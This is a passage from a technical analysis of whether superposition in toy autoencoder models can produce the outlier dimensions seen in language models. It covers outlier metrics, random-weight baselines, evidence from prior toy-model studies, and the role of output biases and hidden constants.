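and the effective threshold is gaA − b_i, which rises with activity. The ideal threshold grows as the square root of k, but a straight line is a good approximation near the average. To follow a three-standard-deviation threshold in the example, ga should be about 0.016, with a bias of −0.082 supplying the rest.

Only the product ga matters, as with a cutoff read from a constant coordinate. If a and g are both 0.128, the component along u averages 0.64, about 11 times the component along an ordinary direction. If a is ten times smaller and g ten times larger, the component along u is no larger than an ordinary one. A penalty on large weights would favour equal a and g, and therefore the large component. This prediction comes from the equations and applies to a modified model, since the standard one has no separate decoder.

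A model would also gain little from such a threshold. With independent features, k varies by about 32% around its average when ten features are active, but by only 3% when a thousand are. Cowsik and colleagues prove that, for very sparse features, even a decoder given the exact set of active features would have an error of order p²n/m per feature, because interference would still distort its estimates of their strengths. A ReLU with a fixed bias comes within a logarithmic factor of that error. In the models they trained with separate encoder and decoder weights, the overlaps between different features averaged approximately zero. Strong shared inhibition would have made that average clearly negative, though weak inhibition could have gone unnoticed.

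## What would count as an outlier in a toy model?

In a toy model, "outlier" can refer to a feature vector much longer than the rest, a direction that carries far more than its share of the activation, or a single coordinate with very large values. A model can have any one of these without the others, so a direction shared by all features could look like an outlier on one test and ordinary on another. Only the large coordinate matches the outlier dimensions of language models.

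### Long feature vectors

The simplest test uses only the weights. It compares the longest feature vector with a typical one:

max_i |W_i| / median_i |W_i|

The ratio is 1 when all the vectors have the same length. It is misleading when the model leaves many features out. Guo and colleagues trained toy models on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow models, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the rest had vectors close to zero. If more than half the vectors are close to zero, the median length is too, and the ratio becomes very large even though no vector is unusually long. The median should therefore cover only the features the model represents.

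Researchers often also measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, write this as

D_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

D_i can't replace the length test because it is never above 1. A vector perpendicular to all the others scores 1 whether its length is 1 or 100. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also warns that the measure misses magnitude. In its example, a vector about a millionth as long as the others still scores 1, but the formula used there has |W_i|² in the numerator. With |W_i|⁴ instead, that vector scores almost zero.

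### Heavy directions

Finding a heavy direction requires the hidden states as well as the weights. The matrix E[hhᵀ] holds the average product of every pair of coordinates. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the largest mean square that h has along any direction, and its average eigenvalue is the mean square along a typical one. The test is

λ_max / (average eigenvalue)

which runs from 1, when all directions carry the same amount, to m, when every hidden state lies on one line.

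A feature adds |W_i|² E[x_i²] to the mean square along its own vector, so a long vector doesn't necessarily create a heavy direction. A vector ten times longer than the rest adds no more than an ordinary one if its feature fires a hundred times less often. Many vectors of ordinary length can also create a heavy direction together if they all point slightly the same way.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) uses the top eigenvalue's share of the total, which is the ratio above divided by m. This share can exceed 0.9 in the middle layers of language models, and the paper proves that one token with an enormous hidden state is enough to cause this. A high share in a toy model therefore needs to be recomputed without the largest hidden states.

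It also matters whether the experimenter subtracts the average hidden state first. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the covariance matrix, which does subtract it. A coordinate that equals 60 on every input has no variance, so its large value doesn't show up in the covariance matrix. Leaving out such coordinates would be a serious omission here, because *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Dick, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dominant activation outliers of language models largely to the average.

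### Large coordinates

Kurtosis measures how unevenly a hidden state's size is spread over its coordinates:

kurtosis = (1/m) Σ_k h_k⁴ / ((1/m) Σ_k h_k²)²

It is 1 if all entries have the same magnitude and m if only one entry is nonzero. The standard definition subtracts the mean of the entries first, which makes little difference when that mean is near zero.

Elhage and colleagues, in their work on privileged bases, explain why randomly oriented features give a value of 3. One can draw a random direction by taking m independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. A hidden state is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. Its entries therefore behave like Gaussian draws, whose average fourth power is three times the square of their variance. A higher value shows that some coordinates are special, and when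 they randomly rotated their model's hidden states, the value returned to almost exactly 3. A value of 3 is weaker evidence that no coordinates are special, because features with Gaussian strengths also give 3.

The figure of 3 holds only for wide models. For a random direction in m dimensions, the expected kurtosis is 3m/(m + 2), which is 2.8 for m = 30 but only 2.1 for m = 5. Kurtosis cannot exceed 5 when m = 5, so it is not very informative for very small toy models.

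Kurtosis is also high if a different coordinate spikes on each input, which would not be an outlier dimension. A second measure checks that the same coordinate is large throughout. It averages the absolute value of each coordinate over inputs and divides the largest average by the median one:

max_k E|h_k| / median_k E|h_k|

The tests can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose the first of 100 coordinates is always 10, and each of the other 99 is +1 or −1 at random. Now suppose we rotate the hidden space so that the constant vector points equally along all 100 coordinates and adds exactly 1 to each.

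| Test | Constant in one coordinate | Constant spread over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue over average | 50 | 50 |
| Kurtosis | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Largest over median mean absolute value | 10 | 1 |

The rotated state has a very heavy direction but no large coordinate. Rotation also removes large coordinates in language models. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measures the crest factor, a vector's largest entry divided by its root mean square. The crest factor of the inputs to the models' layers ranged from 7 to 47 before rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation, about what a few thousand Gaussian numbers would give.

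### The baseline from random weights

Features in the standard toy model are never negative, so the average hidden state is usually not zero. This nonzero average alone creates a heavy direction, even in an untrained model with random weights.

Suppose the features are independent and each has mean μ and variance σ² (an always-active feature would break this assumption). The average of x_i x_j is then μ² for two different features and σ² + μ² for a feature with itself. Putting this into h = Wx gives

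E[hhᵀ] = σ² WWᵀ + μ² s sᵀ, where s = W_1 + … + W_n

If the vectors have length 1 and spread evenly, WWᵀ has the same eigenvalue, n/m, in every direction. The last term adds μ²|s|² along s and nothing elsewhere. The overlaps between random vectors average to zero, so |s|² is about n. The eigenvalue along s, divided by any of the others, is therefore

(σ²n/m + μ²n) / (σ²n/m) = 1 + mμ²/σ²

The toy model's strengths are uniform, so μ = p/2 and σ² = p/3 − p²/4, and the expression becomes 1 + 3mp/(4 − 3p). This equals 3.4 for m = 30 and p = 0.1, and 8.6 for m = 1,000 and p = 0.01. Dividing by the average eigenvalue instead, as in the test above, gives 3.2 and 8.5.

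The ratio does not depend on the number of features, n, so this heavy direction does not come from superposition. The ratio even shrinks as features become sparser, falling for m = 30 from 91 when every feature is always active to 1.2 when p = 0.01. An experimenter who saw only the value of 8.6 could easily mistake it for an effect of crowding.

Trained weights are not random, and the ratio is extremely sensitive to how they differ. If the average overlap between two different unit vectors is c̄, then

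|s|² = n + n(n − 1)c̄

An average overlap of about zero fits both random Gaussian weights and vectors that sum to zero, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, but the two cases give different ratios. With 10,000 features, m = 1,000 and p = 0.01, vectors that sum to zero have c̄ = −0.0001 and a ratio of 1, while c̄ = 0 gives 8.6 and c̄ = 0.001 gives 84. Reporting |s|²/n is therefore better than reporting an average overlap rounded to zero. If training removes the shared direction, as the equations for the standard model suggest, the trained model should score below the random one.

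The assumption of even spread is reasonable for trained models, though not exact. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and found that the models used nearly all of their capacity. They also prove that full use of capacity divides the features into groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace. The groups can differ in density. For example, three features at 120° in a plane and an opposite pair on a third axis give WWᵀ the eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the top eigenvalue is 1.2 times the average. Small departures of this ratio from 1 are therefore a normal result of packing.

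The safest comparison is a simulation that keeps the length of every trained vector, replaces its direction with a random one, feeds in the same inputs and repeats this many times. Matching the lengths ensures that a few long vectors, or many vectors near zero, affect the trained model and the simulation equally. The formula alone is too rough for small models because random vectors don't spread quite evenly. For 60 features in 30 dimensions, the expected ratio is about 4 rather than the formula's 3.4, and |s|² varies by about a quarter from one draw to the next.

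*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) uses such a comparison to show that a test could not detect anything at one token position in a language model. Directions that should have scored high on the test scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random data with the same covariance reached 0.557 at its 95th percentile.

### Measures from transformer research

Fixed cutoffs don't carry over to toy models. Elhage and colleagues counted residual-stream values above 6, as Dettmers had. In a toy model with 10,000 features, m = 1,000 and p = 0.01, a typical coordinate has a root mean square of 0.18, so a value of 6 would be 33 times that. Fixed cutoffs are unreliable even across language models. *SignRot* (2026) compares a fixed threshold for massive outliers with a criterion based on the two-peaked pattern that these outliers leave after rotation. In the last layer of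 LLaMA3-8B, the threshold selected about three tokens per sequence, of which only 5% had the pattern. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the threshold selected no tokens, although almost three per sequence met the other criterion.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) looks at weights instead and flags rows or columns whose length is more than four standard deviations above the mean. In a toy model, the rows of W correspond to the m hidden coordinates. But one of m values can be at most about √m standard deviations above their mean, so this rule can never flag a coordinate when m is 17 or less.

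Measures that don't depend on overall scale carry over better, as He, Noci and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They take the root mean square of each coordinate over all inputs, then compute the kurtosis of those m numbers. The result is about 1 for random weights, rather than 3. In a 125-million-parameter model with default settings, it averaged 25.6 across layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) instead computes kurtosis separately for each dimension. In a toy model, that would mostly detect sparsity. With random weights and one active feature on average, each coordinate has a kurtosis of about 8 across inputs. A coordinate that is large and nearly constant need not stand out.

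In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) reports both excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) and the largest-to-median ratio of mean absolute values, because an outlier's size and its persistence in one dimension don't always go together. A standard transformer with 160 million parameters had an excess kurtosis of 81 and a ratio of 34. Vemula also measures how concentrated the outlier is on the first token, which has no counterpart in a model without tokens.

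He and colleagues also use a largest-to-median ratio, but they compute it within each input before averaging. This changes the baseline a lot, because the largest entry in any list of Gaussian numbers is well above the median. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, propose an entropy-based alternative to kurtosis. They divide each squared entry by the sum of all the squares to get shares p_k, and compute log m + Σ p_k log p_k. The result is 0 when all the shares are equal and log m when one share is 1 and the rest are 0.

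The table below gives approximate expected values for random unit vectors, with 10,000 features, m = 1,000 and p = 0.01. The last row is Simon and colleagues' γ, which is large when the hidden state is nearly constant.

| Measure | Random weights | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue over average | 8.6 | 1,000 |
| Kurtosis within each hidden state | 3 | 1,000 |
| Kurtosis of the coordinates' root mean squares | 1 | 1,000 |
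| Largest over median mean absolute value | below 1.1 | none |
| Largest over median within each hidden state | 5 | none |
| Entropy measure | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| γ | 0.09 | none |

Random weights thus produce a heavy direction, s, that is not visible in any single coordinate. The hidden state's value along s is far from constant, since its mean is only 2.7 times its standard deviation.

The ratio of mean absolute values is the most direct evidence of an outlier dimension, since it requires one fixed coordinate to be large on average across inputs. A ratio of 2 in this model would be far above the baseline but much smaller than the 34 that Vemula measured, so an experiment should report the size of the effect as well as whether it beats random weights. It should also check that the coordinate is large on most inputs, because a few extreme values can raise the average.

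## Do existing toy models already show outliers?

A limited search of arXiv found no experiment that varies the number of features in a toy model and measures whether an outlier dimension grows. Indirect evidence comes from several groups that have trained many toy models in superposition and published the lengths and arrangement of the feature vectors. They weren't looking for outliers, and they describe the weights in much more detail than the hidden states. But in the standard toy model the weights determine the hidden states, so an outlier as large as those in language models would show up in the weights.

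### Adding more features

Elhage and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of feature count. They trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and each feature vector's squared length was either about 1 or about 0. They report that the number of features stops mattering once it is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, while doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features the model learns. The surplus features get vectors close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the hidden state, however many there are.

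Guo and colleagues provide a theoretical reason. For the feature strengths in their experiments, their estimate of how many features a model represents per dimension, when it can't represent them all, reduces to

1/(p log(1/p))

which is about 38 at p = 0.005. The formula contains the firing probability but not n. It holds only in a limit that experiments can't reach, so the figure of 38 is rough. Still, it agrees with the earlier finding that adding features at a fixed p eventually just adds to the number the model drops. Making the features sparser is what crowds the hidden space further. Neither result concerns individual coordinates, but a coordinate can hardly keep growing with n if the extra features never reach the hidden state.

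### How evenly the vectors fill the hidden space

A heavy direction could still come from how the model arranges the features it does represent. The matrix WWᵀ, known as the frame operator, describes this arrangement. Each of its eigenvalues is the sum of the feature vectors' squared components along its eigenvector. If the features are independent and equally frequent, the variance of the hidden state along that eigenvector is proportional to the eigenvalue.

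In the broadest survey, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models, each with 1,024 features of equal importance and sparsity. They combined 32 widths m, from 16 to 512, with 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, using two random seeds for each combination. For each model, they added up D_i, the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself. This sum can't exceed m, and it was approximately m throughout the sweep, a result they call capacity saturation.

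Saturation puts a strong constraint on the arrangement. With F = WWᵀ, the share D_i equals |W_i|⁴/(W_iᵀFW_i). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|W_i|⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i)

so D_i is at most W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. These upper limits add up to exactly m when the vectors span the whole hidden space. The sum of the D_i can therefore reach m only if every feature reaches its own limit, which happens only when W_i is an eigenvector of F.

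Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups that don't interfere with one another. Ivanov and colleagues prove that each group is a tight frame, meaning that its vectors cover their subspace evenly and F has a single eigenvalue λ there. If a group has k vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, their squared lengths add up to k. This total must equal λd, so λ is k/d, the number of features per dimension.

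The table applies this to a feature with its own dimension and to the shapes that Ivanov and colleagues list. A square antiprism has eight corners, which form two parallel squares, one turned 45° relative to the other.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
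| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 2.67 |

The largest eigenvalue is less than three times the smallest, so typical hidden-state values differ by a factor of at most 1.6 between these arrangements. The dedicated dimension has the smallest eigenvalue, whereas the noise-suppression hypothesis describes a network that reserves a few dimensions for one purpose and keeps very large values in them.

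The eigenvalues describe only how the hidden state varies around its average. That average is μ(W_1 + … + W_n), where μ is the mean of a single feature. In every arrangement in the table except the dedicated dimension, the vectors sum to zero, so the average is zero. In a model with 30 features, each with its own dimension, and p = 0.1, the hidden state's mean square along the direction of its average is 3.4 times that in any perpendicular direction. Superposition removes this heavy direction in a model that stores 60 features as opposite pairs in the same 30 dimensions.

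### What capacity saturation can miss

Capacity saturation doesn't rule out a long vector, because D_i ignores the length of a vector that is perpendicular to all the others. If such a vector had length 10, its direction would have an eigenvalue of 100. Reconstruction error prevents this, because the standard toy model uses the same vector to write and to read a feature, so the output would be 100 times the input. The table's eigenvalues therefore hold only if the lengths are close to 1, and they increase somewhat when vectors lengthen to compensate for a negative bias. For inputs with one active feature, the vectors in the best pentagon have a squared length of 1.37, which raises its eigenvalue from 2.5 to 3.4.

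The sum of the D_i is also insensitive to a single unusual direction among hundreds. Suppose that vectors of length 1 cover the space evenly except along one direction, which has R times the average eigenvalue, and that every feature has the same share of its squared length there. The equations then give

Σ_i D_i = m / (1 + (R − 1)²/(m − 1))

In a model with 512 dimensions, the sum is 99% of m for R = 3, 97% for R = 5, 86% for R = 10 and 38% for R = 30. Ivanov and colleagues found that the sum fell slightly below m at high sparsity, where a few features spread across several eigenspaces. Their result is therefore good evidence against a direction with R = 30 shared by all features, but much weaker evidence against one with R = 3.

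Even R = 3 could matter if every feature had a component of the same sign along that direction. With 1,024 features, 512 dimensions and a sparsity of 0.9, the hidden state's mean along that direction would be about 16 times its root mean square along an ordinary direction. The direction would look like a clear outlier in the hidden states, although the model would still be using 99% of its capacity. Ruling this out requires knowing the average overlap between feature vectors as well as the capacity.

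### Lengths, biases and average overlap

The experiments by Guo and colleagues give both vector lengths and average overlaps. In their models with 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, every vector started at length 1 in a random direction. They trained these models with the Adam optimiser for 30,000 steps, using new data at each step. Continuing to 50,000 steps changed nothing.

In narrow models, which drop some features, the vectors for the represented features have nearly equal lengths, and so do the vectors for the dropped features. In wide models, all the vectors have nearly equal lengths. The biases follow the same pattern. No separate group of unusually long vectors or unusually large biases appears at any width.

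These models represent far more features per dimension than the shapes in the table. At a width of 350, the model represents all 10,000 features, or about 29 per dimension, so the average eigenvalue of WWᵀ is roughly 29. An outlier would require one direction to have a much larger eigenvalue than the rest, which a high average doesn't establish.

Guo and colleagues tested the arrangement in a variant of the standard model where all vectors have the same length but can point in any direction. Once the standard model is wide enough to represent every feature, the two models have very similar losses, vector lengths and biases. In every setting they tested, the average and variance of the cosines between different features were both as low as possible.

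The average cosine rules out a same-sign shared direction, at least for the variant. At its minimum, the vectors sum to zero, so every hidden coordinate also averages zero. Unless such a coordinate is always zero, it must take both signs, whereas outlier dimensions in language models nearly always keep one sign.

The minimum variance implies that the vectors cover the space almost evenly, so all coordinates have nearly the same mean square. The variance is less sensitive than the average cosine to some outliers. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, a direction with R = 3 would raise the total squared overlap by only 0.4%, which would be hard to see on a plot. But if all the features' components along that direction had the same sign, it would raise the average cosine to about 0.003, compared with a minimum of −0.0001 for 10,000 features.

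Guo and colleagues also changed how much the number of active features varies between inputs. With 20 active on average, independent features give a variance of about 20, and the experiments used variances as high as 200. A threshold that rises with total activity would be more useful then, so a shared direction might help more. The vector lengths and biases still formed one or two groups. But Guo and colleagues measured the average overlap only for independent features, and a shared direction could exist without making any vector unusually long.

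Cowsik and colleagues had earlier found this uniformity in models with separate encoder and decoder weights. In their model with 512 features and p = 0.045, the standard deviation across features was only 0.01, both for how strongly each feature reached its own output (about 1.29) and for the bias (about −0.18). In models with 8,192 features, the variance of the interference was nearly identical for every feature. They also built a set of weights by hand in which all features play equivalent roles, and its loss matched that of the trained models, so a model evidently doesn't need to treat any feature specially to perform well on such data.

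This uniformity is weaker evidence about hidden coordinates, because it is a property of the product of the encoder and decoder matrices. The decoder can undo any rescaling of a hidden coordinate, so one coordinate could be very large without affecting the model's outputs. The standard toy model uses a single matrix to encode and decode, so rescaling a hidden coordinate would change its outputs.

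### Models with imposed vector lengths

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) trained models with 1,000 and 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. When superposition was weak, the vector lengths were close to 0 or 1. When it was strong, they clustered around two values, one slightly below 1 and one above it, with the more frequent features in the upper cluster. Again, there was no sign of a few extremely long vectors.

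These lengths are poor evidence about what superposition does by itself, because Liu and colleagues controlled the degree of superposition by acting on the lengths directly. For weak superposition, they used ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. For strong superposition, they replaced it with a term that pulls each vector's length towards 1. That term would have shortened any very long vector, and it also kept vectors for features the model might otherwise have dropped.

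It may also explain an unusual result in some of the strongly superposed models, where the rarer features overlapped heavily, with mean squared cosines around 1. These vectors were nearly parallel or nearly opposite, and many such vectors on one line give WWᵀ a very large eigenvalue. But when features differ in frequency, a direction that is heavy in the weights doesn't have to be heavy in the hidden state. Suppose that a model has 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, all with vectors of length 1, that one feature is active on average, and that frequency falls as 1/i², where i is a feature's rank. If the 500 rarest features all lay on the same line, the eigenvalue there would be at least 500, while the average is 10. Yet these features fire so rarely that together they would add only about a thousandth as much to the hidden state's mean square as the most frequent feature.

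Liu and colleagues also compared their toy models with four families of language models, including OPT, in which Dettmers had reported very large outliers. They looked at the matrix that turns the final hidden state into predictions, treating each token as a feature. There are far more tokens than dimensions, yet every token had a vector of nonzero length, and the mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, as it does in the toy models. This kind of overlap therefore occurs both in language models with large outliers and in toy models with no reported ones. That suggests outliers depend on something else, but the comparison covers only the output matrix, not the residual stream, where Dettmers found them.

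### The case against sufficiency

The experiments by Elhage, Guo, Ivanov and their colleagues use almost exactly the conditions under which superposition alone would have to produce an outlier. Their models have an output bias, no normalisation and, in the most relevant runs, equally frequent features. As crowding increased, the models represented more features per dimension, with feature vectors of similar length arranged fairly evenly, across a wide range of widths and sparsity levels.

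This counts strongly against the claim that superposition alone can produce outliers as large as those in language models. In Vemula's transformer, one coordinate was 34 times larger than the median. For a toy model with 1,000 dimensions to reach that ratio through variation around a zero average, a single coordinate would have to contain more than half of the feature vectors' squared length, which is incompatible with an even arrangement. A large nonzero average could produce the same ratio with much less squared length, but the average must be zero if the vectors sum to zero.

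The evidence against small outliers is weaker. A coordinate two or three times larger than the others could go unnoticed in these studies, because none reports the mean absolute value of each coordinate or the kurtosis of the hidden states. The measurement that rules out a nonzero average comes from the variant with equal vector lengths, and extending it to the standard model is a reasonable inference because the two agree closely. Guo and colleagues also used a single random seed for most settings. In the settings they repeated with ten seeds, the loss and the number of represented features barely changed, but an outlier that developed in only a few runs might not affect either quantity noticeably.

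These experiments barely test whether superposition contributes to outliers when some other condition holds. They don't remove the bias or normalise the hidden state, and a shallow autoencoder has no later layers that could use a shared large value. They also provide little evidence about strongly correlated features. Guo and colleagues point out that if all features always fired together, a single vector could represent whether they were active. The hidden state could then lie on one line, with all of its magnitude in one direction, but the cause would be correlation in the data rather than a shortage of dimensions.

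## What happens if the model has no output bias?

In the standard toy model, the output bias supplies the threshold that filters interference. Many language models have no such bias. *OLMo* (2024), which introduces an open language model, leaves out all bias terms to make training more stable and cites LLaMA and PaLM as precedents. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives Gemma as another example, and *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses the bias-free design of Llama 3. But some recent models keep their biases. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) has them in every linear layer because removing them made a 1.3-billion-parameter model worse.

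Without a bias, a unit can still subtract a fixed amount from its input if part of the hidden state is the same for every input. Training without a bias could therefore favor a constant in the hidden state, possibly a large one. The predictions below follow from the model equations, and no experiment has tested them in a toy model.

### Why a threshold needs a constant

Without its bias, the standard toy model becomes x' = ReLU(WᵀWx). If every input doubles, every output doubles too, so a false signal is always the same fraction of the true signal that caused it. No choice of W can create a cutoff of fixed size.

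In the pentagon, which stores five features in two dimensions, a model without a bias does best by shortening its vectors to a squared length of 0.84. The expected squared error with one active feature is then 0.053, compared with 0.016 when the model has a bias. Storing only four features, in two opposite pairs, gives an error of 0.067, so storing the fifth feature helps little without a bias.

A model needs a threshold only when it stores more than two features per dimension. In m dimensions, up to 2m vectors can avoid positive overlaps with one another, for example as m opposite pairs, so the ReLU alone is enough up to that number.

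Toy models usually include a bias for this reason. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) adds a learnable bias and a ReLU to its model with superposition, but not to its model without superposition. Negative biases are common in other autoencoders too. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) notes that regularised training tends to produce them in the hidden units of most common types of autoencoder.

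### A hidden constant with tied weights

Suppose the model has no output bias but can add a constant vector c to its hidden state:

h = Wx + c

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh)

A transformer could get such a constant from its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Each position receives exactly one embedding, so a component that all embeddings share is the same at every position.

To lower every readout by θ, each feature vector needs a component of size a = θ/|c| pointing against c. Write W_i = v_i − a·u, where u is the direction of c and v_i is perpendicular to it. The readout is then

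W_i·h = Σ_j (v_i·v_j) x_j − θ + θ²A/|c|²

where A is the total activity, x_1 + … + x_n. The last term is unwanted excitation. It arises because the same vectors write the features into the hidden state, so each active feature cancels a little of the constant. The hidden state's component along u is |c| − aA, and if this reaches zero, so does the threshold.

The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions with ten active on average, so A averages 5. A threshold of 0.2 is close to the best bias for that model. The last column compares the constant with 0.058, the root mean square along an ordinary direction.

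| Length of c | Component a | Average excitation | Threshold left | Length of c relative to an ordinary direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.19 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.198 | 173 |

With a constant of length 1, the excitation cancels the whole threshold. Increasing a doesn't help, since the excitation grows with a² and the threshold only with a. A constant can provide an average threshold of at most |c|²/(4A), so a threshold of 0.2 requires a length of at least 2.

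Longer constants also make the threshold steadier. Total activity has a standard deviation of 1.8, so at length 1 the excitation varies by 0.072, which is more than the ordinary interference (0.055). At length 4 it varies by only 0.0045, and lengthening the constant further gains little. Tied weights therefore favour a constant several units long, but not unlimited growth.

### A hidden constant with separate decoder weights

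If the decoder has its own weights, the encoder can keep the features perpendicular to c while the decoder reads c with a weight of −a. This removes the unwanted excitation. The outputs then depend only on the product a|c| = θ, so they do not determine the length of c.

Weight decay favours a long c because many outputs share it. If r features each need the threshold and training penalises all squared weights equally, the cheapest solution minimises

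|c|² + r·a², subject to a|c| = θ

The shared-cutoff calculation from the discussion of the threshold version applies here too, and gives the constant a length of |c| = √θ·r^(1/4). With θ = 0.2, the length is 1.4 for 100 features, 2.5 for 1,000 and 4.5 for 10,000. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a constant of length 4.5 is 77 times the root mean square along an ordinary direction.

Plain gradient descent with very small steps could also lead to this length, even without weight decay. It keeps the difference between |c|² and r·a² fixed throughout training, so if both start near zero, they stay equal, which gives the same formula. Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, doesn't preserve this balance, because it gives weights steps of similar size even when their gradients differ greatly. If |c| and a grew at the same speed, both would end near √θ, or 0.45, however many features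 there were.

A model with separate encoder and decoder weights could also set its threshold without a constant, by deriving it from total activity. All features would share a direction, with component a in the encoder and −g in the decoder. An average threshold of 0.2 requires ga = 0.04, so if a and g are equal, both are 0.2. The value along the shared direction then averages 1.0, which is 17 times that of an ordinary direction. Because this method needs a component in each of 10,000 encoder vectors, its weights add 800 to the sum of squares that weight decay penalises, whereas the constant and the weights that read it add only 40. A network with access to a constant should therefore learn to use it instead.

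### What the predictions depend on

Superposition affects these formulas only through θ. Without positive interference, the best threshold is zero and the constant has no use. The predicted length should therefore be zero until the model stores more than two features per dimension, and then grow slowly as features are added. At a fixed threshold, having ten times as many features multiplies the predicted length by only 1.8.

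That slow growth comes from the number of outputs that read the constant, not directly from overlap. Changing the hidden width while keeping the features the same separates the two effects. Going from 1,000 dimensions to 250 doubles the interference and raises the threshold to about 0.4, so the constant grows from 4.5 to 6.3. But the ordinary directions double in size, so the constant becomes less of an outlier, falling from 77 times their size to 55.

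The calculation also assumes that features are independent. Correlated features may need less filtering. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, if the features vary along no more than m independent directions, even a linear autoencoder can arrange them so that inactive features receive exactly zero interference.

The constant's length also depends on which weights the penalty covers and how heavily. If the penalty leaves out c, lengthening the constant always lowers it, and only diminishing returns limit the constant's growth. If the penalty on c is 16 times as heavy as the penalty on the decoder, the predicted length halves.

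The hidden constant can still be useful when the model has an output bias, if training penalizes that bias. Suppose weight decay applies equally to both. For 10,000 features, separate biases of −0.2 add 400 to the penalty, ten times as much as the constant does. The penalty is smallest when the biases contribute 0.01 to the threshold and the constant contributes 0.19. If weight decay doesn't apply to the biases, they add nothing to the penalty and the constant has no advantage.

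The constant takes up most of a dimension. This matters little in a model with 1,000 dimensions, but a very small model may do better if that dimension represents features instead. For example, five features fit in three dimensions as two opposite pairs and one feature by itself, and this arrangement needs no threshold.

### Biases and large dimensions in trained models

The evidence from open models doesn't show that models with biases have fewer outlier dimensions, which we would expect if missing biases were the main cause. Qiu and colleagues observed persistently large dimensions in both Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS. According to *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a technical blog post, GPT-OSS has biases in its attention, expert and router layers, while Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models have none. The two differ in many other ways, and weight decay might have limited the size of the biases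 in GPT-OSS, but outlier dimensions can evidently form in a model that has biases. Qiu and colleagues could also reduce these dimensions by adding a learned scaling factor, rather than a bias, before normalisation.

Biases do seem to replace massive activations, which are a different kind of large value. GPT-2 no longer developed them when Sun and colleagues trained it with explicit key and value biases. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieved something similar without retraining. It gave each attention head of an image model a fixed extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, after which no layer had tokens with abnormally large hidden states. In both cases the large values had been confined to a few tokens, unlike those of an outlier dimension.

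There is better evidence that the large values in some models are mostly constant across tokens. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao et al.) examines the largest 0.1% of activations in Qwen3-0.6B at different stages of training. Early in training, these came mainly from variation between tokens. Late in training, the average over tokens accounted for a median of about 95% of their squared size in deep layers. A threshold learned from a hidden constant would grow this way, but so would a constant used for anything else.

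A constant may be useful to a network even if there is no interference to filter. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) trained autoencoders with a ReLU in the hidden layer. The autoencoders came close to the error of principal component analysis, which involves no superposition, only when they had separate decoder weights and trained biases. Without trained biases, apparently only about half of the hidden units were active enough to be useful. The biases helped keep units active, which is the opposite of filtering. A language model with no bias in its final layer could also use a constant to favour frequent words.

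### Deleting the dominant channel

*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* offers the most direct test of what a constant does in a trained language model. The study's 11 models include the transformer that broke down without its dominant channel. All 11 have 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and the same training recipe, and they differ only in the sequence mixer, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Two use softmax attention, which draws on all earlier tokens. The other nine are recurrent, meaning they keep a fixed-size memory and update it at every token. Six of the nine have decay, which gradually fades older contents of the memory.

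The experiment deleted the largest channel at the input to the mixer, or replaced it with its average over tokens, and measured perplexity on the WikiText-2 test set. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Unchanged | Channel deleted | Channel replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 15.66 | 448.70 | 16.89 |
| Softmax attention with normalised queries and keys | 15.66 | 76.61 | 16.08 |
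| Recurrent, no decay | 17.93 | 23.62 | 19.81 |
| Recurrent, with decay, write gate and delta correction | 16.55 | 18.19 | 16.83 |

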